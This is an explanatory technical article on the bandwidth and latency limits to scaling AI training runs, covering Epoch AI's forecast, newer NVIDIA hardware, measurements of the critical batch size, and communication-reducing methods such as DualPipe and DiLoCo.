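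The estimated limit is very sensitive to its inputs. It grows with the square of batch size divided by depth, so doubling the batch quadruples it. It also grows with the square of the run's length, so a six-month run could be four times as large as a three-month one. It falls with the fourth power of block width, so a device that needs blocks twice as wide has a limit one-sixteenth as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the estimate accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

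Since d′ and b′ themselves depend on the hardware, the formula can be rewritten in terms of speeds alone. The limit is then proportional to

(network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (arithmetic speed)⁴.

This explains why the paper finds a lower limit for the H100 than for the older A100. The H100's network is twice as fast as the A100's and its memory is 2.2 times as fast, but its arithmetic is 3.2 times as fast. Together these changes multiply the limit by about 0.7.

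The H100's lower limit doesn't make it a worse chip for large runs, because doubling a GPU's arithmetic speed while keeping the same network never makes a run take longer. It only means that some of the arithmetic capacity starts to go unused in smaller runs. Adding GPUs also speeds up training beyond the bandwidth limit. In the paper's estimate, utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so ten times as many would do about five times as much work in the same time.

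### What the simulation found

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a simulator that includes several levels of network and memory, delays, and pipeline idle time. For each size of run, it searches the possible ways of splitting the model and finds the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. They define the end of efficient scaling as the point where MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

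| Hardware | Dense models, FLOP | Sparse models, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| H100, a tenth of the latency and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

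For dense models, running all connections at NVLink speed raises the H100's limit 20-fold and lowering latency raises it fivefold, but doing both raises it 2,500-fold. With only one improvement, the other constraint soon becomes the limit. Once both are in place, even unlimited network bandwidth raises the limit by less than a factor of two.

Batch size has a larger effect than any of these. A 2024 paper on DeepSeek LLM found that the best batch size grows as compute to the power 0.33, twice the exponent in the baseline. Under that rule, the simulated limit for H100s and dense models rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models had more training tokens than the Chinchilla law recommends.

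These limits don't account for whether anyone could afford the run. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) applied the same model to the GTX 580, the gaming GPU used to train the image classifier AlexNet in 2012. GTX 580s could have supported an efficient run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than GPT-4 is thought to have used, but the run would have required 16 million of them at a cost of about $5 billion. Nobody spent that much on training in 2012, which is why even the largest runs were small.

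### The latency wall

Epoch AI derives a second limit that remains even if bandwidth is unlimited and the buyer doesn't mind waste. A model with N weights needs 20N tokens, so training on b tokens per step takes 20N ÷ b steps. Each step passes forwards and then backwards through the model's L layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. If every multiplication takes at least some minimum time, including the exchange of results between GPUs, a step takes at least 4L times that minimum.

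Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the minimum at 9 microseconds. They found that even the smallest multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100 with NVIDIA's standard software, and they allowed about the same for the network. With 100 layers, a step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months, and at 4 million tokens per step, they would process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the Chinchilla law, this is enough for a model with 440 trillion weights, which would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

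In a pipeline with one layer per stage, each stage handles at least 2L microbatches per step and performs six multiplications on each, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The step therefore takes at least 12L times the minimum time for one multiplication, instead of 4L times. This makes the largest model that can be trained efficiently a third as big and its training run a ninth as large, about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

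Today's runs are far from this limit. In the training of Falcon-180B, a dense model from 2023, a single multiplication took about a millisecond, over 100 times the minimum. But latency is harder to reduce than bandwidth is to increase. A company can get more bandwidth by buying more GPUs and links, but extra GPUs don't speed up a run that is limited by latency. Epoch AI found that latency had improved less since the V100 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction is about the most that anything like present technology allows, which would raise the latency limits 100-fold.

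### The bandwidth limit on newer racks

The paper covers hardware only up to the H100. The estimates below are not from the paper, but they apply its bandwidth formula to NVIDIA's newer systems. They treat each rack as one device and assume the same batch of 4 million tokens, the same 100 layers, and a run of 7.9 million seconds. Memory bandwidth is 8 TB/s per Blackwell GPU, as NVIDIA announced, and 19.2 TB/s per Rubin GPU, as listed on NVIDIA's current product page.

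| Device | 16-bit PFLOP/s | Scale-out, TB/s one way | Memory, TB/s | d′ | b′ | Microseconds per multiplication | Limit, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 7.9 | 0.4 | 27 | 26,400 | 591 | 104 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| GB200 NVL72 | 180 | 3.6 | 576 | 66,700 | 625 | 31 | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| GB300 NVL72 | 180 | 7.2 | 576 | 33,300 | 625 | 8 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Rubin NVL72 | 288 | 14.4 | 1,380 | 26,700 | 417 | 2 | 5 × 10³¹ |

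A Rubin rack's 288 PFLOP/s are 1.44 × 10¹⁷ multiply-accumulates per second, and its scale-out network carries 7.2 × 10¹² 16-bit numbers per second each way. The block width is 4/3 times the ratio of the first rate to the second, or 26,700. Half the memory bandwidth is 3.46 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit numbers per second, which gives a minimum of 417 tokens. The bracketed expression in the formula is 3.1 × 10¹⁷, and its square divided by 1,920 is about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

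The GB200's limit is ten times the H100's only because its scale-up domain is larger. Each GPU does arithmetic 2.5 times as fast with the same scale-out bandwidth, which alone would have cut the limit to about a fortieth of the H100's. Faster memory brings that up to about a seventh. But the limit also grows with the square of the number of GPUs in a device, so going from 8 to 72 raises it 81-fold. Rubin's further 225-fold gain comes mostly from network cards that are four times as fast as the GB200's. The limit grows with the fourth power of network speed, so this change alone would raise it 256-fold.

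Treating the rack as one device works only if its internal links can keep up with the arithmetic. In a Rubin rack, each of the 72 GPUs holds a block about 3,100 weights wide, but at 16 bits the block must be at least 3,600 wide for NVLink to keep up. Traffic inside the rack would therefore take 13% longer than the arithmetic, limiting utilization to 88%, which is still above the paper's threshold of 80%. In a GB200 rack, the same traffic takes less than half as long as the arithmetic.

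These figures are optimistic because the formula leaves out latency. A multiplication at Rubin's limit would last about 2 microseconds, well under the 9-microsecond minimum, so latency would limit efficient scaling first, at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. For GB300 racks, the latency and bandwidth limits are close to each other. If Rubin had as much on-chip memory per GPU as the H100, it could keep all the weights on-chip and avoid the memory constraint. The bandwidth formula would then give 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which has little practical meaning.

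The bandwidth formula can give a far higher limit than the paper's full simulation. For H100s in a SuperPOD, an NVIDIA design that extends NVLink between servers, the formula gives 10³⁴ FLOP, while the simulation of H100s with NVLink speed everywhere gives only 4 × 10²⁹. A simulation of Rubin racks could easily give a limit near or below the second figure, since Rubin has NVLink only within the rack. The safest reading is that the limit for 16-bit training rose at least tenfold between the H100 server and Rubin, and perhaps a hundredfold.

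Number formats change the picture again:

| Rubin NVL72 | Bandwidth limit, FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 16-bit messages and gradients | 5 × 10³¹ |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 8-bit messages and gradients | 9 × 10³⁰ |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 16-bit messages and gradients | 1 × 10²⁹ |

On an H100 or GB200, converting everything from 16 to 8 bits raises the limit fourfold, because arithmetic and data movement speed up equally. But on Rubin, the same change lowers the limit to about a sixth of its 16-bit value, because 8-bit arithmetic runs more than four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. In the last row, bandwidth limits training well before latency does. Many training runs still sum gradients and partial results at 16 bits or more, so the last row may be closer than the first to how companies will use Rubin.

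### Measurements of the critical batch size

The critical batch size is the premise with the most new evidence. Researchers usually define it through a trade-off between tokens and steps. With small batches, doubling the batch halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss (the model's average prediction error), and the total number of tokens stays the same. With very large batches, extra tokens bring almost no reduction in steps. In the formula that Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, take from McCandlish and colleagues,

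tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size).

At the critical batch size, a run therefore needs twice the minimum number of steps. It also needs twice the minimum number of tokens, and so twice the minimum compute.

Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of language models at the chip company Cerebras, the largest with 3.3 billion weights. For each batch size, they trained on different amounts of text, fitted a curve to the losses and used it to estimate how many tokens a model would need to reach a given loss. In one set of runs with a 610-million-weight model and a fixed amount of text, the loss was 2.563 with 252 texts per batch, 2.637 with eight times as many and 2.891 with 32 times as many. The loss was also slightly higher with 63 texts per batch than with 252, at 2.579, which the simple formula doesn't predict.

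They found that the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens and hardly at all on model size. It grew roughly as the number of tokens to the power 0.46 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.47 in a separate 2024 study with a different training method. Under the Chinchilla law, tokens grow as the square root of compute, so these results imply that the critical batch size grows as compute to the power 0.23 to 0.25, faster than the power of 1/6 in the forecast.

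Epoch AI put Zhang and colleagues' rule into the simulator, which raised the limit for H100s from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This revision has the best support of any made to the forecast, because two groups independently measured nearly the same exponent.

The batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens is usually smaller than the critical batch size. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a single formula to a public collection of training runs, with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. The best batch size grew as the number of tokens to the power 0.57 and didn't depend on model size. Batch sizes within a range of about a factor of four wasted at most 5% of the compute. The fit implies that a large enough model could predict text with no error, which is impossible. Schaipp concludes that it captures the effect of model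 size imperfectly, although its rule for batch size closely matches an earlier one from the same data.

The next table extends these rules to the H100's limit, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on about 260 trillion tokens.

| Rule | Kind of batch size | Growth with compute, power | Million tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | Lowest loss | 0.19 | 21 |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Critical | 0.17 | 27 |
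| Schaipp | Lowest loss | 0.28 | 96 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical | 0.24 | 105 |
| DeepSeek LLM | Lowest loss | 0.33 | 530 |

The first row assumes texts of 2,048 tokens. The rules' results differ by a factor of 25 because each rule extrapolates from small experiments over several powers of ten. Zhang and colleagues also define the critical batch more strictly than the formula above, as the point where a run needs 20% more tokens than the minimum. By that measure, the forecast's batch of 27 million tokens would need only about 5% more tokens than the minimum, so the forecast's baseline looks conservative.

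Small experiments can't settle the question, because they may not reach the critical batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The lowest achievable loss varied by at most 0.004, so every batch was below the critical size. Zhang and colleagues' rule would have predicted a critical size of about 0.9 million tokens, though their experiments used a different training method. Schaipp notes evidence that Muon, a newer method for updating weights, also tolerates larger batches than AdamW, which was used for most of these measurements.

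Developers can also change the batch size during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) finds that the critical batch size rises as training proceeds, and argues that the best fixed batch size is roughly the average critical batch size over the run. A run that starts with small batches and enlarges them later can use more GPUs in its later stages without wasting tokens at the start. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026), which tested models of up to about a billion weights, such a schedule reached a lower loss than small or large fixed batches. Companies training large models already use such schedules, but *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that the companies have not disclosed the principles behind them.

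### More tokens than Chinchilla recommends

Many developers train smaller models on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law, because smaller models are cheaper to serve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected this to make the bottleneck worse, since training on more tokens takes more steps and a smaller model has less work to divide among GPUs.

The newer measurements weaken this objection. Suppose a company keeps its compute fixed but trains a smaller model on ten times as many tokens per weight. The number of sequential operations would rise 2.3-fold if the batch size depended only on compute, but only 1.35-fold if the critical batch size grows with the number of tokens, as Bergsma's and Zhang's groups found. The smaller model is also narrower, however, so fewer GPUs can share each of its layers.

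Bergsma and colleagues found that training on extra tokens can even be the better choice for a company that wants to finish quickly. With large batches, their 266-million-weight models trained on 80 tokens per weight needed less compute and less estimated training time than 610-million-weight models trained on 20. The time estimate assumes that companies speed up training only by using larger batches. If companies could also spread a bigger model over more GPUs without losing time, large models trained on few tokens per weight would finish first.

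Reinforcement learning has its own limit. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines its critical batch in the same way, as the batch size at which training needs twice the minimum number of updates. In experiments with eight answers per prompt, training followed the ideal pattern for smaller batches but departed from it at batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts. The forecast covers only pretraining, so companies that use a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning need a separate estimate for that part.

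### Batches, sparsity and depth in real models

Recent models use larger batches than the forecast's baseline allows. For Llama 3 405B, the rule gives 9.5 million tokens per step, but Meta used up to 16 million. For sparse models, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph multiply the batch by the square root of E, the ratio of total to active weights. This gives 26 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which used up to 62.9 million. The rule would allow DeepSeek-V4-Pro's batch of 94.4 million tokens only in a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. A model of V4-Pro's size would need more than 3,000 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, several times Epoch AI's estimate of the number of words of unique text on the indexed web.

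DeepSeek trained three successful models, each with a maximum batch size larger than Llama 3's. This doesn't prove that the batches were efficient, since DeepSeek might have accepted some wasted tokens to keep its GPUs busy.

The square-root rule was a guess when the paper appeared, and sparse models matter to the forecast mainly through it. In the formula, sparsity lowers the limit in proportion to E, and a larger batch raises it with the square of the batch. If the batch grows exactly as the square root of E, the two effects cancel. Real models fit this surprisingly well:

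| Model | Largest batch, relative to Llama 3 | Square root of E |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.9 | 5.7 |

The agreement may be partly luck, since the four models come from two companies and differ in training data and methods as well as in sparsity.

In the paper's version of the Chinchilla law for sparse models, the number of training tokens is 20 times the number of weights, including inactive ones. DeepSeek-V3 also supports this version, since DeepSeek trained it on 22 tokens per weight.

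The forecast was too pessimistic about the depth of the models that companies have built. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph called the lack of research on the trade-off between width and depth a major gap, and based their rule for depth on the dense models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. V4-Pro has only about a third as many layers as the rule gives for its total weights. Since the limit depends on the square of depth, that difference alone raises the limit by a factor of about eight.

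The combined effect on the latency wall is large. The next table multiplies the paper's latency limits by (b ÷ L)² ÷ E for each model, with b, L and E measured relative to the paper's values of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a dense model.

| Values taken from | Change in latency limits | Efficient up to, FLOP | Absolute limit, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| GPT-3 | 0.7 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
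| Llama 3 405B | 10 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10³² |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 9 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10³² |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 | 1 × 10³² | 1 × 10³³ |

A model at the absolute limit in the last row would have about 10,000 times as many weights as V4-Pro. It would probably need more than 61 layers, although its batch would grow too. The table shows how far the limit moves when developers choose large batches and shallow models, as they have since 2020.

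Sparse models have relaxed the latency limit, but the same multiplication doesn't work for the bandwidth limit. The formula assumes that each token visits one expert and that experts are large enough to split into efficient blocks. V4-Pro sends each token to six experts, each much narrower than the blocks that even NVLink requires. For such models, traffic between experts can saturate the scale-out network long before the formula's limit, unless engineers keep each layer's experts within one rack.

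### When training runs might reach the limit

The predicted date is somewhat earlier than the numbers behind it imply. Epoch AI started from a largest known run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of four to five times a year. At those rates, the 400-fold increase to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take 3.7 to 4.3 years from November 2024, ending between mid-2028 and early 2029. The three-year figure fits a threshold closer to 10²⁸ FLOP and growth near five times a year.

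Developers of the most capable models seldom publish how much compute they used, so outsiders estimate it from the size of their clusters. In 2025, Epoch AI listed xAI's Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, as one of the largest clusters, and reported that xAI built it to train Grok 3. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, a sixtieth of the predicted limit. If the largest training run grew fivefold each year from the 2024 starting point, it would reach around 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, a sixteenth of the limit.

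NVIDIA's example of a large training run for Rubin is smaller than that. On a product page, the company compares Rubin with Blackwell by projecting a month-long run that trains a sparse model with 10 trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens. If the model were as sparse as V4-Pro, the run would take about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 1.6 million Rubin GPUs at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. They would use 4 GW, based on NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW. In a study of scaling to 2030 that predates the forecast, Epoch AI considered single sites of 1 to 5 GW possible by the end of the decade. Training at 8 bits would reduce the number of GPUs needed, but by a smaller factor than it raises peak speed.

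Growth in training compute may also slow. Epoch AI expected it to continue at fivefold a year for only one or two more years after 2025, as companies devoted a larger share of their chips to training. After that, growth would depend on building new data centres, power plants and chip factories, and each tenfold increase in a project's scale adds about a year to the time it takes. If the compute used in the largest training run grew only 2.2-fold a year from the end of 2026, the rate at which OpenAI's stock of compute had been growing, it would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2030.

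By then, few companies would use H100s for such a run. On GB200 racks, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is about a tenth of the estimated bandwidth limit. Rubin's limit is far higher than the GB200's at 16 bits throughout, but somewhat lower with 8-bit arithmetic and 16-bit messages. Epoch AI considered a run ten times as big, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, feasible by 2030. That run would be at the GB200's limit. It would be slightly above Rubin's limit with 8-bit arithmetic and 16-bit messages, but well below it at 16 bits throughout.

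Latency is a more distant concern. A run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, where the paper's latency threshold begins, would take 95 million Rubin GPUs even at full 16-bit speed. They would need almost 240 GW, about half of average US electricity generation in 2023. Epoch AI expected power to constrain training first and chip manufacturing second, and the newer evidence on batch size, depth and network speed does not move latency ahead of either. Limited bandwidth could still reduce the efficiency of large runs somewhat before 2030, mainly if companies use Rubin's fastest arithmetic without shortening the messages between GPUs to match.

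## Methods that hide or reduce communication

Engineers can cope with slow links by sending data while the chips compute, sending fewer bytes, or sending them less often. Most of these methods help only once. Halving the size of every message doubles a workload's FLOP per byte, but growth in NVIDIA's ratio of 16-bit compute to NVLink bandwidth would cancel that gain in a little over three years at the rate fitted from the P100 onward, or in about 14 years at the rate fitted from the H100 onward. The main exception is DiLoCo, a family of training methods that has reduced model quality less as models have grown. It reduces only the exchange of gradients between copies of a model.

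### Computing while data is in transit

Running communication and computation at the same time can at most halve the time of a training step, and only when the two take equally long. If computation takes 10 milliseconds and communication takes 30, overlapping them shortens the step from 40 milliseconds to 30. The gain can't be repeated. Once a balanced step overlaps perfectly, faster computation alone can't shorten it, because communication still takes just as long.

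DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best case, since its expert traffic took about as long as its computation. The difficulty was that an expert can't start until its tokens arrive, and the next layer can't start until the results return. DualPipe, the schedule that DeepSeek describes in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), therefore has each GPU work on two microbatches at once, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass:

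1. It divides each microbatch's work into attention, sending tokens to the experts, the experts' arithmetic, and returning the results.
2. It splits the backward arithmetic again, into gradients for the activations, which the previous layer is waiting for, and gradients for the weights, which can wait.
3. While one microbatch's tokens are travelling, the GPU computes for the other.
4. Microbatches enter the pipeline from both ends, so for most of the step each GPU has forward and backward work to pair.

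DeepSeek reports that pairing forward and backward work can hide all of the expert and pipeline traffic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives timings for the whole schedule on 2,048 GPUs. In a 19.9-second step, the paired phase took 14 seconds and idle pipeline time took 2.1 seconds. Most of the rest was unpaired forward or backward work.

Feeding the pipeline from both ends puts layers from two parts of the model on each GPU, so DualPipe needs two copies of the weights. The second copy added little memory per GPU because DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs. The bigger drawback was lost computing power, because DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 cores for communication. These cores forwarded data between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. If arithmetic speed is proportional to the number of cores, then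 with 15% fewer cores, an overlap that could have doubled the speed of a step makes it only 1.7 times as fast.

Faster links can increase the number of GPU cores needed for communication, because a GPU must keep enough data in flight to fill the link during the 2 to 3 microseconds that a message and its acknowledgement take over NVLink. In *Purlin*, Aimuyo, Gandhi and Kozyrakis (2026) measured how many cores this takes with a tuned version of NVIDIA's standard programming interface and with their own software.

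| GPU | NVLink, GB/s | Data in flight, MiB | Cores needed, NVIDIA interface | Cores needed, Purlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 300 | 0.6 | 16 | 8 |
| H200 | 450 | 0.9 | 32 | 8 |
| B200 | 900 | 2.4 | 64 | 16 |

Purlin needs fewer cores because it uses newer copying hardware that lets each core move more data at once. An established communication library adopted that hardware only in 2026, four years after NVIDIA introduced it. Better software can therefore recover much of the computing capacity lost to overlap, but engineers have to rewrite it as the hardware changes.

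DeepSeek's newer method, described in *DeepSeek-V4*, overlaps communication with computation inside a single MoE layer. It divides the experts into small groups called waves. The GPU starts computing a wave as soon as its tokens arrive, while tokens for the next wave travel in and finished results travel out. This made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software that doesn't fuse communication and computation this way. Jobs with small batches ran up to 1.96 times as fast, close to the factor of two that overlap alone can give. However, using arithmetic, memory and network all at once can push the GPU to its power limit and slow it down.

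Even almost perfect overlap can leave a job waiting for communication. *Communicate the Change* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of DeepSeek-V3 running on 128 GPUs in H100 servers. Expert communication took about 60% of each layer's time before overlap and 32% after it. Perfect overlap would have left almost the same share. Every 100 microseconds originally included 60 of communication and 40 of other work, so running the two in parallel would cut the total to 60 microseconds, with 20, or a third, still spent waiting for communication. Only faster links or fewer bytes could shorten such a layer much further.

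Zhao and colleagues calculated a similar minimum time for generating text with DeepSeek-V3. If each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each to nine experts, the two exchanges in a layer take 121 microseconds over 400 Gb/s InfiniBand. Overlap requires two such batches, so each of the 61 layers takes at least 242 microseconds, and a user can receive at most 67 tokens per second. At the NVLink speed of a GB200 rack, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second. Real systems would be slower in both cases, but no overlap schedule could raise the InfiniBand limit to the NVLink limit.

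### Smaller messages

DeepSeek used 8-bit messages only to send tokens to V3's experts, because the results coming back needed more accuracy. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. Those tests also used 8-bit arithmetic, so they don't isolate the effect of the messages.

DeepSeek also tried to shrink the returning results. Zhao and colleagues describe a format called LogFMT, which stores the logarithms of 128 numbers at a time, in equal steps between the smallest and the largest. In simulations on models with about 7 billion weights, the 8-bit version trained more accurately than standard 8-bit formats, and a 10-bit version was about as good as 16 bits. DeepSeek didn't use LogFMT because GPUs compute logarithms and exponentials slowly, and encoding and decoding inside the exchange would have added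 50 to 100% overhead. The company asked chipmakers to build compression into the hardware instead.

Compressing gradients speeds up training mainly on slow networks, and it can reduce model quality. In *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019), Sapio, Canini and colleagues combined recorded training runs on eight machines with published data on compression. Sending only the largest 1% of gradient values made one model train nine times as fast over a 10 Gb/s network, but it lowered an image classifier's score by 10.4%, and a recommendation model failed to learn at all. Sending the largest 10% was safer for quality, but over a 100 Gb/s network it was slower than sending everything, because selecting and packing the values took more time than the smaller transfer saved.

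A newer method, EchoMoE, uses the similarity between successive layers' inputs. Each layer of a language model adds to a token's activations instead of replacing them, so much of what a GPU sends resembles what it sent in the previous layer. Liu and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open MoE model, in groups of four layers. In the first layer of each group, every GPU receives and stores a token's full activations, which are 2,048 numbers. In the next three, the GPUs send only a compressed difference of 512 numbers. The experts' results return as 768 numbers in all four layers.

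Averaged over a group, each layer sends 512 numbers per token to update the stored copies, 384 to the experts and 768 back. The total is 1,664 instead of 4,096, a 59% reduction if each token goes to every server. On 32 GPUs in four servers, the measured saving was 58%. Throughput rose by only 22.6%, because communication was only part of the running time, and the model's average score on 18 benchmarks fell by 3.8 percentage points. That is a large loss for the speed gained, though a company can retrofit the method to an existing model with a tiny fraction of the original training data. The method also works with 8-bit messages at no further loss, so the two savings multiply.

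The saving depends on how deep the model is. In DeepSeek-V3, a simple prediction from the previous MoE layer's input accounts for 88% of the variation in a layer's input, and a prediction from four layers back accounts for 62%. In three models with 30 or fewer MoE layers, the prediction from one layer back accounts for only 60 to 73%. Developers who build shallower models to reduce delays may therefore have less repetition to remove.

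### Less traffic between servers

V3 limits each token to four servers. The router picks the four servers whose experts score highest for that token, then chooses eight experts from those servers.

Once a single InfiniBand transfer has brought a token to a server, NVLink can carry it to additional experts there with little added communication time. NVLink on the H800 delivered about 3.2 times as much bandwidth as InfiniBand, so each token could have used an average of 3.2 experts per server, or about 13 across four servers, without increasing communication time. Tightening the limit to two servers would halve the traffic again, but it would further reduce the model's flexibility by leaving each token only a quarter of the experts to choose from.

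Switches can halve the traffic of an all-reduce by summing the gradients themselves, as they do in NVIDIA's SHARP. Sapio and colleagues built an early version for Ethernet, SwitchML, with programmable switches. Each machine sent its gradients in small packets, and the switch added matching packets from all machines, sent back the sum, and reused the memory for the next set. The switches could add only whole numbers, so the machines first scaled and rounded their gradients.

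SwitchML, which sums gradients in the network switch, made training up to 5.5 times as fast. Halving the traffic can explain at most a twofold speedup. The rest came from replacing software that had not been using the network at full speed. When Sapio and colleagues replayed recorded runs to compare SwitchML with an ideal version of that software, the gain was at most 1.8-fold, and only 5% for one image classifier. NVIDIA's NVLink switches have included SHARP, which also sums in the switch, since the Hopper generation, but it can't reduce the traffic by more than half either.

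Zhao and colleagues suggest extending the idea to experts. A switch could copy a token to all of its experts, so the sender transmits it only once, and add up the results on the way back. They note that summing would be difficult because each token has its own small group of experts and the load is uneven. Even a perfect version would reduce the load on the busier direction of the links by less than half when both exchanges run at the same time, because the GPUs that hold the experts would still have to receive every copy and return every result.

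### Synchronizing less often

Ordinary data parallelism exchanges gradients after every training step. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", lets several copies of a model train separately for many steps before they exchange anything. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, describe the basic algorithm:

1. Several groups of chips, called replicas, start from the same weights and receive different training text.
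2. Each replica trains in the usual way for a fixed number of steps, for example 100.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is called an outer gradient.
4. The replicas average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer uses this average to update the shared weights. It includes momentum, which carries part of the previous updates forward.
6. Every replica continues from the new shared weights.

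Exchanging data only every 100 steps cuts total traffic between replicas by a factor of 100. However, each exchange still sends all its data in one burst, and the replicas stop training until it finishes. The second optimizer also raises the memory needed for weights and optimizer data by two thirds.

Streaming DiLoCo removes most of these drawbacks. The replicas exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule, which reduced the peak load eightfold in a 24-layer model. They continue training during the exchange. They send outer gradients as 4-bit numbers but add them up at 32 bits. The GPUs can keep the extra optimizer data in the CPU's memory until they need it, which reduces the additional GPU memory to about 2% for a model with 100 billion weights.

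Douillard and colleagues compared Streaming DiLoCo with data parallelism by training a 1-billion-weight model on 250 billion tokens, using two replicas. Both methods reached a loss of 2.45, but Streaming DiLoCo cut traffic from 4,418 terabytes to 11, a factor of 400. Exchanging data less often accounts for a factor of 100, and the remaining factor of four matches the change from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers. The team estimated that over a 1 Gb/s connection, the run would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with data parallelism. In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gb/s. Streaming DiLoCo's bandwidth requirement barely rose with model size because larger models also take longer to compute each step.

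Engineers can't reduce communication indefinitely by exchanging updates less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that with more steps between exchanges, the replicas drift further apart and their average becomes a worse update. Overlapping the exchange with training can also make training unstable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reproduced Streaming DiLoCo's overlap without dividing the model into parts, and a 1.5-billion-weight model failed after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the original method's settings.

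The loss penalty depends on the number of replicas and the size of the model. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.4 billion weights with 30 steps between exchanges, and tuned both DiLoCo and data parallelism at each size. The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to data parallelism.

| Weights | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
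|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

A 1.1% penalty in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in compute. Judging by how loss falls with compute in the same experiments, data parallelism could have matched the eight-replica result with about 20% less compute at 2.4 billion weights, and about 30% less at 550 million.

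The first column shows that part of DiLoCo's advantage comes from its second optimizer. A single replica has no other replica to exchange data with, yet it reaches a lower loss than ordinary training. At 2.4 billion weights, the loss is about 0.3% higher with two replicas than with one, and about 1.5% higher with eight. Both gaps shrink as models grow. Charles and colleagues used their results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion weights, and DiLoCo again reached a lower loss than data parallelism, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

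*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team led by Douillard, Rush, Donchev and Charles, removes the need for replicas to wait for one another. A central program running on CPUs collects updates from whichever replicas are ready and counts those from replicas that have processed more text more heavily. The team trained a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens with eight replicas. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Results were also similar for a dense model with 9 billion weights and an MoE model with 3.8 billion active weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can continue on fewer chips after a failure.

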